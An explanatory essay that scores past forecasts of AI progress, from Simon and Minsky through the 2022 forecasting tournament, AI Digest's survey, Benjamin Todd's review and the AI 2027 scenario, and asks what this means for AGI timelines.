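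Forecasters also disagree about how well AI's test results indicate its ability to do a whole job. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. LEAP's median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Their median dates for AGI were about twenty years later. They evidently think an AI could do a full day's programming reliably and still be far from doing most office jobs.

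That doubt is reasonable, because a programming test has a clear goal, while a manager or lawyer often has to decide what the goal should be. The trials in which AI models struggled to run a café and a shop also support it. But the AI Futures Project argues that progress will speed up once AI is very good at AI research, which involves a lot of programming, even if it hasn't mastered every other job. AI could then help solve the remaining problems. If AI researchers are soon working at several times today's pace, those problems seem unlikely to last twenty years.

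The panel might give earlier dates now. On 8 May, three days before LEAP's survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Mythos could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Most of the answers probably came in before METR's report, and all of them came months before METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast sharply. Comparing the project's November dates with the panel's spring answers therefore probably overstates how far apart the two groups are today.

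## How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation". Neither forecast was close to correct when Simon's date passed in 1985 and Minsky's, if a generation is thirty years, in 1997. Both men were leading specialists in AI as well as advocates for it.

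Later forecasters were more accurate for a while, then began to underestimate progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk magazine, compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks with what machines could do by 2023 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Enough numerical forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to score specialists, superforecasters and advocates separately.

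### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

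Four of the questions concerned well-known tests of AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the result that occurred.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
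| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a guess of 50% would have scored. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts.

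The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines in 2024 were 600,000 tonnes from specialists and 320,000 from superforecasters, but the actual amount was about 10,000. The specialists' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

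Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. Anyone who hears an expert's date for a measurable milestone should therefore look first at where the existing trend leads.

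### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast how much AI would progress by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm or fear about AI makes people overestimate its progress, these respondents' forecasts should have been too high.

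| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with a human expert scoring 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
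| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the tests, the median forecaster was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. The task was a little easier than the first column suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks into the survey.

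The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category.

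### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed that article and forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it.

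Todd's own forecasts for the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, fit that pattern. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI Digest's respondents had forecast more accurately months earlier, expecting 40% by the end of 2025.

The panel also badly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the results came out. Progress that the panel expected to take five years took weeks at most. One reader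 pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three different problems between them. That makes the jump less dramatic, but by Todd's account the score kept rising, to 53% by the end of 2025.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters expected about 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. By contrast, Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

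Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and other forecasters may well have made the same mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged progress by points gained, but on a difficult test, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a prediction of 8% a year later, while continued doubling gives 16%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it is often the better guess when a hard test is new.

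### Mathematics

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. By December 2024 AI researchers were instead predicting advances too late. More than a thousand of them took part in that month's AI Impacts survey, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving one of the most famous open mathematics problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

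AI solved one of them 21 months later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proves that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The paper included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had set an unreleased model to work on all six problems still open, using up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

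On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was made with the company's Claude models and runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI had more human help with this proof than with the other. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude for months. The proof therefore might not count in a forecasting question about AI solving such a problem alone, but it would count in one about AI giving substantial help.

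A median of 2054 doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been, because they could still have thought an early date fairly likely. If they thought a solution equally likely in every year, a 50% chance over thirty years would mean about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Todd gave 7% for the period up to December 2027. Other forecasters were less certain that the wait would be long. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with one of the few correct forecasts. Schmidt made it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies' claims, called it "pure fantasy".

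Respondents probably didn't consider the 2054 date very carefully. A year earlier, researchers' combined forecast had put HLMI, which can do every task, at 2047. Solving famous mathematics problems is one of those tasks, so it can't come seven years after HLMI. The two surveys had different respondents, but the mismatch fits the earlier evidence that researchers' dates depend heavily on the question they are asked.

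FrontierMath's organisers also collect unsolved research problems, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI had helped to solve only 10 of 49 by the autumn, including five it solved alone. The best models score far lower on these than on questions with known answers. AI helped with two of the nine problems rated as major advances or breakthroughs and eight of the forty lesser ones, so difficulty hardly seemed to matter, though nine is a very small sample.

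Some sceptics had named this kind of result as the one that would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. Their attitude was "Wake me up when *that* happens!" He complains that people now replace each test as soon as AI passes it. Sceptics who do this are being as unfair as advocates who change the target of a forecast. But his colleagues gave no date or probability, so their view can't be counted as a failed forecast.

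### Scoring the advocates by the same rule

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" made unusually detailed predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Changes that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months at the first rate and about 16 months at the second.

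The scenario overestimated the pace of progress most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by the middle of 2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. It also had OpenAI valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about four months early. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

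The 65% depends on how the graders combine their results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Although they were grading their own work, they thought the lower figures were the better guide. The length of software tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so a strict scorer should use 0.66.

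AI 2027 predicted progress too early, but its error was smaller than that of many cautious forecasts, which predicted it too late. Todd, for example, expected AI to take about five years to reach a FrontierMath score that it nearly reached in a little over one. AI 2027 also depicted somewhat faster progress than its own team expected, since their median dates were later than 2027.

Company leaders' predictions have a worse record when checked at their deadlines. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, five had been settled and one of those had come true. It predicted that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's system did so with 35 points out of 42. The table gives the wording of the four that the site counts as missed.

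| Speaker | When | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher then working part-time at Google | 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because AI will do better than they do within five years | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 |
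| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 |

Musk's claim was clearly wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in April 2026 the best AI that METR had tested could complete software tasks 80% of the time only if they took an expert no more than about an hour and a half. If "probably" means 75%, as on Kent's scale, Musk's Brier score for this claim is 0.56. That is poor, but better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad, because he gave the actual outcome a 25% chance and they gave it 2.3%. One claim each is too little to judge who forecasts better, but Musk's record on driverless cars is a good reason to expect his dates to be too early.

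Amodei's claim is harder to judge because he didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Most people who heard the original remark would have thought he meant programmers in general, and in that sense it was wrong. He had also said AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. Altman's forecast can't really fail because he said "may", so the website was harsh to count it as a miss. Hinton also hedged, saying it might take ten years.

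Todd, by contrast, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He thinks a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. His finding and the website's 20% can both be right, because the website counts near misses as misses and picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the least careful. But Todd's rule is based on claims about the near future, and nobody has yet tested whether what leaders forecast for ten years away also takes up to three times as long.

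### Are these the right things to score?

Most of the forecasts above concern test scores. These are easier to predict than AI's effects on jobs or economic growth because tests, unlike office jobs, have a past trend and a clear result. A company may also take years to reorganise its work around a new tool, even a good one. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 69 forecasting questions about AI that had been settled by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern.

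More recent evidence on economic effects is mixed. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that they were right. But customers spent far more on AI than even AI Digest's respondents had expected, which is hard to explain if the models only do well on tests. Still, $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world economic output, so revenue can grow very fast for several years before it shows up in national growth figures. The record therefore gives good reason to expect more capable models than most forecasters do, but weaker reason to expect the economy to change sooner than they do.

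The scored questions are also a biased selection. The tournament asked 172 questions and only 38 had answers after three years, so its results don't yet cover slow or distant changes. Organisers also tend to ask about tests that AI is currently failing but might soon pass, and AI companies work hard to raise their scores on those tests. Vague statements can't be scored. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns against the race to build AGI, as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, a claim that no observation could disprove.

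Todd's findings also call for some caution. He had argued publicly for early AGI dates, so he benefits from finding that AI wasn't overhyped, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he made his LEAP forecasts in advance, reports his own misses, and relies on scores and revenue figures that others can check. The organisers of the tournament and of LEAP also found that experts had underestimated AI's test scores, and superforecasters gave lower probabilities than specialists on all four of the tournament's AI questions. His conclusion about the direction of the error therefore seems sound, though his ranking of the groups is less certain.

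Someone who now moves every expert forecast earlier is assuming that the latest error will continue, and it may not. Simon and Minsky expected too much, the researchers of 2016 were about right, and those of 2024 expected too little. Forecasters also learn, and Todd says that his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025.

### From the pace of progress to AGI dates

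So far, accuracy in forecasting the next year's test scores hasn't shown whose AGI date to believe. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Forecasters can agree about how quickly AI will improve on tests and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil can hold that view without expecting slower progress on tests if he thinks that most of the work needed to reach AGI will remain after models achieve high scores. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while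 real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model that beats human experts on the seven problems may still be unable to run a research project.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result for long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with how worried they were about human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy could still be a useful guide, since 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, may be too few to identify the best forecasters.

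The mathematics results are a stronger challenge to late AGI dates, because the researchers had expected a famous open problem to be one of the last things AI would solve. They were wrong about the order in which AI would master tasks, so their dates for other tasks also deserve less trust. But those dates could be too early or too late. AI passed a test that almost no human could pass while it still struggled to run a shop, and its early successes don't show how long the remaining tasks will take.

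The first direct tests of AGI forecasts are close. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. An affirmation would favor the specialists' forecast by a factor of nine, but the lack of one would hardly help anyone choose between the forecasts, because superforecasters rated that outcome only about 1.1 times as probable as specialists did.
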